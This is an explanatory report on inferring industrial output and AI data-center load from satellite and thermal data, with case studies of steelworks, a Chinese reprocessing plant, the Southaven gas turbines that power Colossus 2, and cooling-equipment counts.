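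To estimate a furnace's output in tonnes from its radiant heat, analysts have to calibrate against production records. A large steelworks consumes energy at a rate of thousands of megawatts, but most of its hot metal is behind brick and steel. A satellite detects only the heat exposed to the sky, which may change with how workers pour metal or handle slag as well as with how much they make.

### Steel production from hot spots

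Nightfire's pixels are too coarse to separate the units within a steelworks, so researchers estimating steel output mostly use Sentinel-2's 20 m shortwave infrared bands, where molten metal can outshine the morning sunlight.

TransitionZero's *Satellites and steel decarbonisation* (2024) describes the method behind Climate TRACE's steel estimates. Staff outlined 2,301 blast furnaces, coke ovens and other units by hand at 345 steel plants. Software collects the hot spots that satellites detect over each unit, and their intensity helps to estimate the plant's output. The method covers only plants that smelt iron ore in blast furnaces and refine the iron with oxygen, which made 71 percent of the world's crude steel in 2023. It leaves out electric arc furnaces, which mainly melt scrap.

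Hot spots clearly show whether a blast furnace is on. The US Steel plant in Gary, Indiana, had four blast furnaces operating at the start of 2020. By early May, three had ramped down because of the pandemic, and Climate TRACE reports that the change was evident in Sentinel-2 and Landsat images.

Estimates of how much is produced are less certain. In TransitionZero's *The Spotlight Effect* (2021), the estimates differed from monthly national statistics by 18 percent on average, and by 9 to 28 percent depending on the country. Errors for single plants are probably larger, since some of them cancel out in a national total. TransitionZero acknowledges that the lack of plant-level data makes the method hard to test. Climate TRACE uses production statistics as well as hot spots in its heavy-industry estimates, which may partly explain why they agree with national totals. According to Lancellotti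 and colleagues, peer-reviewed methods accounted for 37 percent of the manufacturing emissions it estimates as of May 2026, compared with 99 percent for power.

*Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, gives more detail on how such an estimate works. One of its three indices is

(reflectance at 2.2 µm − reflectance at 1.6 µm) / reflectance at 0.8 µm.

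Sunlit concrete scores around zero or below. Hot metal adds more light at 2.2 micrometers than at 1.6 unless it is extremely hot, which raises the score. The researchers counted each pixel that scored at least 0.1 as an "activation", added up a year's activations at the two blast-furnace sites in Spain, and fitted a line through zero relating that sum to the country's steel production. They did the same for France and Germany. With lines fitted to 2016–2023, they then estimated production in 2024:

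| Country | Error of the 2024 estimate, across the three indices |
|---|---|
| Spain | 8.8 percent too low to 5.7 percent too high |
| France | 0.1 to 14.6 percent too high |
| Germany | 12.6 to 15.1 percent too low |

These errors are not small compared with that of a naive guess. Spain produced between 11.4 and 11.9 million tonnes in each of 2023 and 2024, so repeating the 2023 figure for 2024 would have been wrong by about 4 percent at most.

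The preprint also reports R² values of 0.93 to nearly 1 between activations and national output, but they are weak evidence. When a regression line is forced through zero, statistical software usually calculates R² relative to a prediction of zero instead of the mean. If steel output varied by 10 percent around its mean and the number of activations never changed, R² calculated this way would still be 0.99.

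A more basic problem with the plant-level results is that the researchers had no output figures for the two Spanish sites. They divided the national total between them by capacity, 22 percent to one and 78 percent to the other. About 69 percent of Spanish steel in 2024 came from electric arc furnaces at other sites. A yearly sum of activations also depends on the number of clear days. The index excludes the roughly 5 percent of pixels bright enough to saturate the sensor, which probably removes some of the most intense activity.

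The changes at individual units are more persuasive. Gijón's coke ovens had been idle since 2013, and activations returned as the company brought two rebuilt ovens to full operation in 2020 and 2021. Between 2019 and 2020, when the company had cut production, activations fell by about half at a Gijón blast furnace and by about 30 percent at the Avilés steel shop. The researchers treat these percentages as general trends, which seems right. Hot spots can probably show that a furnace has stopped or that a plant has slowed sharply, but there is no good evidence yet that they can distinguish 80 percent load from 95 percent.

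### Steam at a reprocessing plant

Steam can indicate that a process has started even when nothing on the site is hot enough to glow. China has built a plant at Jinta, in Gansu province, to recover plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel, but has not announced that it is running. The plant first dissolves the fuel in nitric acid heated to about 90 °C and later uses steam for distillation, so boilers have to run when the plant does. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, reports regular steam from the neighboring boiler house since January 2026 and concludes that the plant has probably started. An earlier article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the Japanese think tank where Kobayashi works, made a similar inference about a Chinese breeder reactor from the large volume of water it discharged.

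Zhang (2026), in *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, puts the start earlier, by mid-2025 and perhaps in late 2024. An image from November 11, 2024 shows light plumes over the boiler house's six stacks, and an image from January 26, 2026 shows them more clearly. Zhang cautions that such plumes may be invisible in warmer weather. January is the coldest month at Jinta, so the steam could have become conspicuous that month even if the boilers had been running for a year. Kobayashi cites Zhang for the steam, so the two analyses are not independent.

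Operators might also run the boilers to test equipment, heat buildings in winter or supply other plants on the site. Zhang thinks one of these plants, a second reprocessing plant, could already be operating, while Kobayashi expects it by the early 2030s.

Even if the first plant is running, its steam is a poor measure of how much fuel it processes. Zhang estimates that the plant would separate about 2 tonnes of plutonium a year at its full capacity of 200 tonnes of fuel. At a tenth of capacity it would separate 0.2 tonnes a year, and the boilers might still release visible steam on every cold day. A long period at low output would not be surprising, because China's smaller pilot plant seems to have started around 2010 and, by Kobayashi's account, did not run stably until about 2019.

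### Traffic, stockpiles and tanks

Vehicles can reveal a site's routine if images are frequent enough. In *Detection via Persistence*, Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues describe a trial by Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and the satellite company BlackSky. Over two weeks in May 2018, they ordered 33 images of an industrial plant under construction from seven satellite operators and received 26, or about two a day. Six of these came within 25 hours.

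The six-image sequence was the most useful part because vehicle numbers rose and fell during the day in a way that suggested buses were dropping off and picking up workers. A satellite that always passes at 10:30 a.m. would have missed this pattern. Image-comparison software found thousands of changes in fewer than 50 pictures, more than the analysts could examine. The trial did not estimate output, and the paper includes no staff or shipment records to check the interpretation against.

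Ground-truth tests are more common for traffic on public roads, where counters exist. Lancellotti and colleagues report that Climate TRACE cross-validated its road transport models against average daily traffic recorded by roadside devices in the United States. This supports the traffic estimates, but estimating a factory's output from trucks would require a further test against its shipments, because a truck may be full or empty.

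Storage tanks allow a more direct calculation, because many crude oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil. In slanting sunlight, the tank wall casts one shadow on the ground outside, proportional to the height of the tank, and another on the roof inside, proportional to the empty space above the oil. If the shadows are 24 m and 6 m long, the tank is three quarters full. But the shadows show only how much oil is stored, and production equals shipments plus the change in stock. A tank at a refinery could fill because output had risen or because a tanker was late. Similarly, the size of a coal pile at a power station depends on deliveries as well as on how much the plant burns.

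A data center has even less to count, because it has no stockpile of its product and needs few trucks. Its staff would come to work whether the chips were busy or idle, and heavy traffic is more likely to mean that the site is still under construction.

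## Nitrogen dioxide plumes from the gas turbines that power a data center

Some data centers burn gas in turbines to make their own electricity. The flame in a gas turbine is hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine into nitric oxide. Outdoors, much of this turns into nitrogen dioxide, which absorbs violet and blue sunlight strongly enough for satellites to map it. The two gases together are called nitrogen oxides, or NOx.

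The main test case is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which by July 2026 held roughly 770,000 chips and could draw nearly 1 GW. Its operator, SpaceXAI (xAI in some sources), powers it from a gas plant about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi, made up mostly of turbines on trailers. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, and a year later state records listed 69, with a total capacity of 1,771 MW.

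Those records were hard to get. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* counted 59 turbines in July 2026, using correspondence obtained through a public records request. The company had last acknowledged 27, in January. An analyst still using the January figure in July would have underestimated the plant's capacity by about half. Mississippi treats the turbines as mobile equipment, which exempts them from the usual air permits.

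Only 14 of the turbines have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn about 90 percent of the NOx into nitrogen and water. The others inject water to cool the flame, which is less effective.

### From hourly images to a two-week plume

Researchers at MIT and Carbon Mapper, a nonprofit that tracks emissions, measured the plant's exhaust with TEMPO, the US instrument that maps nitrogen dioxide every daylight hour. A TEMPO pixel is about 2 by 4.5 km, larger than the whole site, and Memphis already had plenty of nitrogen dioxide from other sources. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* therefore begins with simple averages. From April to July 2025, before the turbines arrived, the highest values were over the city. In the same months of 2026, the peak was just north of the plant and 66 percent higher, and the average within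 10 km was 50 percent higher. Winds were about 15 percent weaker in 2026, which would explain only a small part of the increase.

To estimate how much the plant emitted, the researchers grouped the images into half-month periods. They discarded cloudy images and those with an average wind below 3 m per second. They rotated the rest around the plant so that the wind pointed the same way in every image, then averaged them. Rotation puts the plant's plume in the same place in every image, while pollution from elsewhere in the city lands in a different place each time and blurs in the average.

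Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the same plant in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*. Surface winds were below 3 m per second in 37 percent of their observations from April to July, but those observations contributed about three quarters of the increase in nitrogen dioxide, because the gas builds up in slow air. The MIT team would have discarded less than 37 percent of its images, because it applied its wind limit to the average wind through the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which is usually faster than the wind at the surface. Still, its method works worst in slow winds, when the signal is strongest.

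Rotation blurs the city's pollution but does not remove it, so the researchers made the same kind of rotated average from images taken between December 2024 and June 2025, before the turbines arrived. They scaled it to match the upwind side of each new average and subtracted it. What remained should be the plant's plume, plus anything else that changed nearby. Software then outlined the plume as the area downwind where nitrogen dioxide was at least two to three standard deviations above the noise.

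### The cross-sectional flux method

Imagine a line on the ground that crosses the plume at right angles to the wind. Everything the plant emits has to pass over this line, unless it reacts first. The amount passing each second is the amount of gas above each meter of the line, added up along its length, times the wind speed. The cross-sectional flux method uses this to calculate the source rate:

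NOx source rate = wind speed × (nitrogen dioxide added up along the line) × 1.38.

The factor of 1.38 ± 0.10 accounts for nitric oxide, which TEMPO does not measure. In daylight, ozone turns nitric oxide into nitrogen dioxide while sunlight turns it back, so the two gases settle into a fairly stable ratio.

Suppose the plume is 10 km wide and adds an average of 2 × 10¹⁵ molecules of nitrogen dioxide above each square centimeter. That is about 1.5 milligrams per square meter, or 15 grams per meter of the plume's length. With a wind of 4 m per second, about 61 grams cross a line drawn across the plume each second, or 220 kg per hour. Multiplying by 1.38 gives about 300 kg of NOx per hour. A 10 percent error in the wind speed would change this estimate by 10 percent.

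The researchers repeated the calculation along many lines at different distances from the plant. Lines close to the plant give values that are too low because the exhaust uses up the nearby ozone, which stalls the conversion to nitrogen dioxide. Lines far downwind also give values that are too low because some of the NOx has already turned into nitric acid. The researchers therefore averaged only the top 20 percent of the estimates. Using the top 10 or 30 percent instead changed the result by less than 1 percent.

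### Calibration on seven power plants

The researchers tested the method at seven US power plants with continuous stack monitors. From December 2024 to June 2026, the satellite estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and by 1.44 to 1.89 at individual plants. The correlation between estimates and monitors was 0.77. Part of the correlation comes from differences between large and small emitters, so the method probably tracks changes at a single plant less well than the correlation suggests.

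Other TEMPO studies have also underestimated emissions. The researchers cite one of 14 large plants whose estimates were low by a factor of four, and a more recent one, which used a different version of the nitrogen dioxide data, whose estimates were about 30 percent low. They corrected for the bias in their own estimates for Southaven by multiplying them by 1.78, which raised the average after February 2026 from 489 to 870 kg per hour.

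It is uncertain whether the same correction is right for Southaven. The seven plants are in remote places, and the researchers subtracted the average upwind value there as background instead of a map of earlier pollution. In a city, where the background is noisier, averaging the highest fifth of the estimates could pick up more noise and make the result too high. The result could also be too low. Qiang and colleagues point out that TEMPO's software assumes a vertical distribution of nitrogen dioxide that does not include the new turbines. It therefore tends to underestimate gas released near the ground, and the stacks on the trailer-mounted turbines are only about 8 to 11 m high. If the correct factor is within the range for the seven plants, the average would be between about 700 and 920 kg per hour.

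### The estimates and their errors

The MIT team first detected a plume in December 2025, with emissions of 530 ± 220 kg per hour. Emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg per hour after February and peaked at about 1,250 ± 235 kg per hour in August 2026. The average was about 19 times the total of about 47 kg per hour that the permit allows for a permanent plant on the same site, where all 41 turbines have SCR. That limit does not apply to the temporary turbines.

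A single two-week estimate has a random error of 213 kg per hour, about a quarter of the average. This error is the typical scatter of the seven plants' estimates around the calibration line. If the same turbines dropped from full load to 80 percent, emissions would fall by about 170 kg per hour, which is less than the error. Some of the scatter comes from lasting differences between plants, which would cancel when an analyst compares one plant with itself. But the 11 two-week estimates after February still had a standard deviation of 150 kg per hour, and it is not possible to tell how much of that was real variation.

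The ±165 on the average combines this 150 with an uncertainty of 68 in the correction factor. It is cautious for a mean of 11 estimates, because the random error of the mean would be only about 80 if their errors were independent. However, a bias specific to Southaven could be larger than either 80 or 165.

There is much less doubt that the gas comes from the turbines. Qiang and colleagues compared each TEMPO image from 2026 with images from the same date and hour in 2024 and 2025, then subtracted the change in reference areas 10 to 20 km away. By this measure, nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines was about 49 percent higher from April to July. TROPOMI, a European instrument that passes over once a day, also recorded a rise at Southaven, the most anomalous at any of 656 urban locations in the United States in any year since 2020.

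The researchers also checked other explanations. When they rotated all three years' images by the 2026 winds, the downwind side showed a clear increase over the upwind side. With the 2024 or 2025 winds, the increase almost disappeared, as expected if the source is new. Two other gas plants are nearby, one only 1.5 km away, but they would have had to emit about 75 times what they reported to produce the increase.

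### Why emissions do not give the load

The difficulty is in converting a source rate to a load. Three quantities determine the emissions:

emissions = capacity × utilization × emission factor.

A satellite measures the left side of the equation, and state records give the capacity. The utilization and the emission factor remain unknown, so an analyst needs one to calculate the other.

The MIT researchers noticed that emissions lagged behind installed capacity and inferred that only part of the fleet was running. That is plausible, but seven of the first eight turbines to arrive had SCR and would have emitted very little NOx even at full load. TEMPO could also detect the plant only once it emitted enough. Qiang and colleagues found only a small increase through March 2026. When they accumulated observations month by month from February, the increase became statistically clear only in May,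 five months after the MIT team's first detection.

The researchers then calculated an "emission intensity" of 0.93 ± 0.18 grams per kilowatt-hour for the turbines without SCR by dividing 870 kg per hour by 933.5 MW, the average installed capacity of those turbines over the period. This gives emissions per kilowatt of capacity, as they state in their methods section. It equals emissions per kilowatt-hour generated only if every turbine ran at full load the whole time, which contradicts their interpretation of the lag.

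The following table shows how much the assumed emission factor matters.

| Emission factor (grams per kWh) | Basis | Implied utilization of 933.5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | Average for turbines without SCR in Qiang and colleagues' inventory | 203 percent |
| 0.66 | Highest factor for any model in that inventory | 141 percent |
| 0.93 | Assumes full load | 100 percent |
| 1.3 | Hypothetical | 72 percent |

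The first two rows are impossible, so either those factors or the satellite estimate must be wrong. In the last row, an error of 165 kg per hour would put the utilization anywhere from 58 to 85 percent, even if 1.3 were exactly right.

### What the running hours suggest

Unusually for a data center, ground truth is available from a table of running hours for June 2026, which the operator's consultant gave to the state regulator. Qiang and colleagues used the table to build an engineering inventory of emissions. Of the 59 turbines listed, 52 ran, for a total of 21,439 hours. If all 59 were on site for the whole month, they ran for an average of about 50 percent of the available hours, with turbines with SCR averaging 71 percent and the others 44 percent.

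Running hours do not show how much power a turbine generated while it was on, so Qiang and colleagues assumed 80 percent of capacity, with a range of 60 to 100. They also applied the June pattern to April, May and July. They estimated that the turbines without SCR generated about 460 MW on average over those four months, or 37 percent of their capacity. Assuming 60 to 100 percent instead of 80 gives a range of 28 to 46 percent.

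The turbines could run well below capacity even while the computers were busy. By August the plant had 1,771 MW of turbines for a data center that could draw nearly 1,000 MW, so even at full load the data center would have needed little more than half of that capacity. The operator would also want spare turbines. Some of the data center's power could also come from elsewhere. Reuters found records of two more turbines for the project at a site it could not locate.

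The inventory's average for April to July is 216 kg per hour (162 to 269 over the range of loads), about a quarter of MIT's satellite estimate of 870 kg per hour for a slightly longer period. To reach the satellite estimate while generating 460 MW, the turbines would have had to emit about 1.9 grams per kilowatt-hour. Stack tests of two similar turbines in California measured 0.36 and 0.38 grams per kilowatt-hour.

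Qiang and colleagues also checked the inventory against public data on the gas that a pipeline company scheduled for delivery to the site. From mid-July to September, the deliveries implied emissions of 181 to 309 kg of NOx per hour, which fits the inventory. But the calculation relies on the California stack tests, so it supports the inventory's figure for generation more than its figure for emissions. The turbines could emit more NOx in service than in tests, for example if the water injection worked poorly, though neither study shows this. The correction factor of 1.78 could be too large for this site, but even the uncorrected satellite estimate of 489 kg per hour is more than twice the inventory's.

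The pipeline data look more useful than the satellite data for estimating load, because gas consumption is closely tied to electricity output, whatever happens to the exhaust. However, US disclosure rules make the pipeline data public, and an outside observer could not count on having them in another country.

### Emissions can change while the load stays the same

Comparing a site with its own past cancels an error in the emission factor only if the error is constant. At Southaven, the factor changes with the turbines the operator chooses to run. In the inventory, it ranges from 0.04 grams per kilowatt-hour for turbines with SCR to 0.66 for the dirtiest models. Qiang and colleagues calculate that running the cleanest turbines first in June would have cut the health damage from NOx, which is roughly proportional to emissions, by 20 to 34 percent while delivering the same electricity.

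Expiring authorizations could have a similar effect. Those for the turbines with SCR expire at the end of 2026, while most of the others expire between March and July 2027. The average emission factor of the authorized turbines would then be about 16 percent higher in January than in December. An analyst who assumed a constant factor might mistake this increase for a rise in load.

In August and September 2026, the increase in nitrogen dioxide near the turbines was about 2.4 times as large as from April to July, although the capacity without SCR had grown by only 20 percent. Weaker winds explain about a third of the difference. The rest could be due to higher output, dirtier operation or differences in atmospheric chemistry, which the satellite data alone cannot separate.

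Counting the turbines that are running avoids the need for an emission factor. Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* showed more than a dozen of the 27 turbines on site running in early 2026. Running turbines are easy to spot in thermal images because their exhaust leaves at roughly 450 to 530 °C, far hotter than anything a data center's cooling equipment releases. A satellite such as HotSat-2 might make the same count at night. The count would cover only one moment, though, and a turbine at half load would probably look much like one at full load.

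### When the signal disappears

Working pollution controls would remove most of the nitrogen dioxide signal. The MIT researchers say their method could not detect emissions at the permitted 47 kg per hour using TEMPO, which is unsurprising because its random error over two weeks is 213 kg per hour. If the permanent plant replaces the trailers as planned, emissions should fall by about 95 percent, even if the data center is running harder.

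Averaging over a longer period helps, but probably not enough. Qiang and colleagues estimate that their April-to-July images could detect a source of about 100 kg per hour. This assumes the increase they measured came from emissions of 216 kg per hour, the inventory's estimate. If the true rate was closer to 870 kg per hour, the threshold would be about 400 kg per hour. At the inventory's factor of 0.04 grams per kilowatt-hour, turbines with SCR would emit about 40 kg per hour while generating 1,000 MW. A site would therefore need at least 2,500 MW of these turbines at full load to be detectable, and perhaps as much as 10,000 MW.

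The permit application for a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, lists ten gas turbines, all with SCR, and stack tests on seven of them measured about 0.02 grams per kilowatt-hour. Qiang and colleagues found no significant change in nitrogen dioxide there between 2024 and 2026. An observer could not tell from that result whether the turbines were running all the time or not at all.

An operator who wanted to hide a training run could also remove the signal at modest cost. Based on Qiang and colleagues' figures, retrofitting SCR on 29 of the Southaven turbines (891 MW combined) would cost about $120 million in 2019 dollars, plus running costs. The operator could justify the retrofit on health grounds, since they estimate that the fleet's NOx causes about four premature deaths a year.

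Grid power removes the signal more completely than emission controls do. The emissions then come from power plants, often far away, that also serve other customers, so nobody could attribute a change in them to one data center. Nitrogen dioxide is therefore useful only for sites that generate their own power with poorly controlled turbines, and its absence is not evidence that a data center is idle.

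### Carbon dioxide plumes from single plants

Measuring carbon dioxide would avoid the uncertainty in the NOx emission factor, because selective catalytic reduction (SCR) does not remove carbon dioxide and the amount emitted per kilowatt-hour depends mainly on the fuel and the turbine's efficiency. In the Southaven inventory, the fuel needed per kilowatt-hour differs by about a third between the most and least efficient models, while the NOx emission factor differs by a factor of 16. An analyst with a good carbon dioxide measurement could therefore estimate the plant's output fairly closely.

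Carbon dioxide from the turbines is hard to measure remotely. At the inventory's average output of about 590 MW from April to July, the Southaven turbines would emit roughly 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hour. In a plume 2 km wide with a wind of 4 m per second, that would raise the total amount of carbon dioxide above the ground by only about 0.16 percent, whereas nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. Even 2,000 MW coal stations, which at full load emit about seven times as much carbon dioxide as the Southaven plant, are hard to measure.

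Besides the twenty OCO-2 snapshots of fourteen plants, *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* lists a few later studies with OCO-2 and its successor OCO-3. The largest used fifty observations of twenty plants. Another team measured seventeen US coal and gas plants using aircraft and PRISMA, an Italian satellite. These studies show that a single large plant can be measured from above, but two or three observations per plant are too few to show whether it ran at a steady load for a month.

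Neighboring sources are also a bigger problem for carbon dioxide than for nitrogen dioxide. The gas plant 1.5 km from the Southaven turbines emits only about 21 kg of NOx per hour and hardly affects the nitrogen dioxide measurements. If its controls are as good as those on the SCR turbines, that rate corresponds to several hundred megawatts of output, and its carbon dioxide emissions would be comparable to those of the turbines. The two plumes would overlap, so an analyst would have to subtract the plant's share using data from its stack monitors.

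Europe's planned Copernicus CO2 Monitoring mission (CO2M) is meant to offer new opportunities to measure individual plants. It had not launched by February 2024, when WattTime and TransitionZero wrote that such satellites might be years away. Like OCO-2, it would not be able to observe a plant at night or through cloud.

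## How heat leaves a data center and what that reveals about its load

A data center that buys its electricity from the grid emits almost no exhaust gas on site, so an observer has to look at the outdoor equipment that releases its heat to the air. The type of equipment determines how much the observer can learn about the data center's load.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

The heat starts in the server racks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips, stands a little over 2 m tall and draws more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Blowing air over the chips can't remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on them. The coolant passes the heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the hall.

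Operators have several ways to get the heat out of the water:

| Equipment | How it works | What is visible from above | Main effect of weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative cooling tower, usually paired with an indoor chiller | Some of the water evaporates into moving air | Large round fans, often several meters wide, and sometimes a vapor plume | Warm, dry air hides the plume |
| Air-cooled chiller | A compressor pumps refrigerant through coils, and fans blow air over them | Box-shaped units with rows of small fans | Hot days make the compressor work harder |
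| Dry cooler | Fans blow air over pipes of warm fluid, with no evaporation | Arrays of fans, never a plume | Cold days let the fans slow down |
| River or lake discharge | Warm water flows out of the site | A warm patch in the water | Sun and wind also change the water's temperature |

The fans on air-cooled chillers are usually distinct only in images sharper than 30 cm per pixel, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Water-cooled chillers are normally indoors, hidden from satellites. Discharging heat into rivers is uncommon in the United States, where the Clean Water Act regulates it.

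Dry equipment has to move much more air than a cooling tower to remove the same heat. In the earlier example of a gas-fired plant, each kilogram of air passing through the tower carried away about 59 kilojoules, mostly as water vapor. Air that warms by 10 °C without picking up water carries away only about 10 kilojoules, so a dry cooler needs about six times as much air.

The electricity that a chiller's compressor uses also ends up as heat. If a chiller needs one unit of electricity to remove four units of heat, a data center with 100 MW of heat in its halls would release 125 MW outdoors. When the outdoor air is colder than the water, the operator can switch the compressors off and let the heat flow out by itself, which engineers call free cooling. The same computers would then release little more than 100 MW. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, by the semiconductor research firm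 SemiAnalysis, attributes 60 to 80 percent of the electricity that data centers use for purposes other than computing to cooling, mainly to chillers. Even with a perfect measurement of the heat, an analyst would therefore need to know whether the compressors were on to calculate the computers' load.

### Why exhaust temperature does not give the load

The heat that dry air carries away is

heat rejection = mass flow of air × 1.006 × warming of the air,

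with the heat in kilowatts, the flow in kilograms per second and the warming in kelvin (a difference of one kelvin is the same as one degree Celsius). Removing 100 MW with air that warms by 10 kelvin takes about 10,000 kg of air per second, or roughly 8,500 cubic meters.

If the load falls to 60 MW, the operator has a choice. Cutting the airflow by 40 percent would keep the exhaust just as warm as before, and leaving the airflow alone would let the air warm by only 6 kelvin. Settings in between are possible too:

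| Heat rejection | Airflow (kg per second) | Warming of the air |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 10,000 | 10 K |
| 60 MW | 10,000 | 6 K |
| 60 MW | 7,500 | 8 K |
| 60 MW | 6,000 | 10 K |

An image showing exhaust 10 kelvin warmer than the outside air would fit both the first and last rows. The analyst would need to know the airflow to tell them apart.

Operators tend to run many fans slowly because a fan's airflow is proportional to its speed, but the power it needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed. If a site with 100 fans needs 60 percent of its full airflow, running 60 fans at full speed takes 60 percent of full fan power, while running all 100 at 60 percent speed takes about 22 percent (0.6³). An image of the site at 60 percent load could therefore show every fan turning. A count of running fans would probably be informative only at low loads, where the fans reach their minimum speed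 and the operator starts to switch some off.

The weather changes the exhaust temperature as well. A dry cooler that receives water at 45 °C might warm the air by two thirds of the gap between the water and the outside air. On a 30 °C day the air warms by 10 kelvin. At 0 °C it warms by 30 kelvin, so the fans need to move only a third as much air for the same heat. A site at 60 MW in winter could then have exhaust three times as far above the outside temperature as the same site at 100 MW in summer. The operator could also keep the fans at full speed in winter and let the water get colder, so an analyst with perfect weather data would still have to guess the control settings.

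Exhaust temperature sets an upper limit on the load. If the fans can move at most 10,000 kg of air per second and the exhaust is only 4 kelvin warmer than the intake air, the site is rejecting no more than about 40 MW. A good thermal measurement could therefore show that a site was well below full load, but a warm exhaust would not show that it was near full load. The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of the fans' maximum airflow.

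Spare equipment loosens the limit further. Operators install more cooling than they need so that the computers can keep running during a breakdown or repair. In a 4 MW design published by Datacenter Forum, an industry event organizer, six pumping units of 750 kW each are enough to circulate the chips' coolant, and two more are spare. The eight together could handle 6 MW, but the liquid-cooled part of the load is at most 3.8 MW. Those units are indoors, but spare chillers and dry coolers outdoors also loosen a limit based on counting equipment from above. A site with a third more cooling than it needs would appear to be at 75 percent load when its computers were at 100 percent.

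### Estimating capacity by counting fans

Epoch AI uses cooling equipment to estimate something easier than load, which is how much computing hardware a site could support. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling in a high-resolution image.
2. Count the units and the fans on each unit, and measure the fans' diameter or the area that a unit covers.
3. Estimate the capacity of one unit with a regression fitted to the published specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
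4. Convert the total to electrical power.

The last step uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

IT power is the most power the computing hardware draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. A building with 100 chillers of 1.7 MW each and a cooling overhead of 1.1 would have an IT power of about 155 MW, and a peak PUE of 1.4 would put the whole facility at about 216 MW.

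The product specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on the operating point its designers chose. Fan speed is a large part of this uncertainty, because the estimate uses a fan diameter measured from an image but an assumed fan speed. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, reported on an earlier version of the method and attributed the factor of two to fan speed.

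In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors. Where it could compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. This range probably understates the model's error a little, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors. A separate analysis found that 80 percent of IT power estimates were within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 200 MW would usually mean a true value between about 140 and 280 MW.

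One of the closest matches between Epoch AI's cooling model and a permit is at a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW under an industry convention that assumes the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C). At that flow, each degree Celsius of cooling corresponds to about 38 MW, so the towers would reject only about 150 MW if the water cooled by 4 °C. The agreement is good evidence that the model can estimate a tower's rated capacity, but it doesn't show how much heat the towers release on a given day.

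Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause larger errors than uncertainty about fan speed. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be dry, air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard halls, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

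Other evidence can narrow the range. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power capacity, some based on cooling and others on chips or direct reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

### Colossus 2

As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Colossus 2 second, with 946 MW of IT power. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic ranks first, with 1,037 MW. The gap is about 10 percent, much less than the typical error, so the order could easily be reversed.

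Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the site's growth from satellite images, drone footage and company filings:

| Date | Cooling equipment | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW | None yet |
| October 19, 2025 | Roughly matches the first group of chips | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | First array of dry coolers almost complete, two more under construction | 239 MW |
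| April 6, 2026 | First array running, second about half built | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW | 946 MW |

SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reported 119 chillers in August 2025, and that count is probably reliable. It put their total capacity at roughly 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each.

The 946 MW in the last row matches the roughly 830 MW of AI servers in the company's stock-market filing, multiplied by the 1.14 that Epoch AI allows for other computing equipment. It does not come from counting fans. The cooling count gave a figure about 10 percent lower, and Epoch AI treats it as support for the filing. In a country where companies publish no such filings, an analyst would have only the cooling count and whatever the site's power equipment suggested.

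The cooling count was most useful when it contradicted the owner's claim. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. According to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026), Epoch AI replied two days later that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, too little to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. At the power per chip implied by the company's later filing, that many chips would need about 1,050 MW. Even with twice the estimated cooling, the largest error that the specifications suggest, the site would fall far short.

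Operators can also install cooling before the computers it will serve. In that same month, Epoch AI's timeline lists 239 MW of IT power in operation, while the cooling could support 350 MW. An analyst who estimated the hardware in use from the cooling would have overestimated it by nearly half.

### Start dates without utilization

Some satellite images show whether a building has started up. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, uses colored fringes around the cooling-tower fans as part of its evidence. Many satellites record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. The fringes show that a fan is turning, but they would be a poor guide to its speed, because the blades look alike and a fast fan may turn a long way between exposures.

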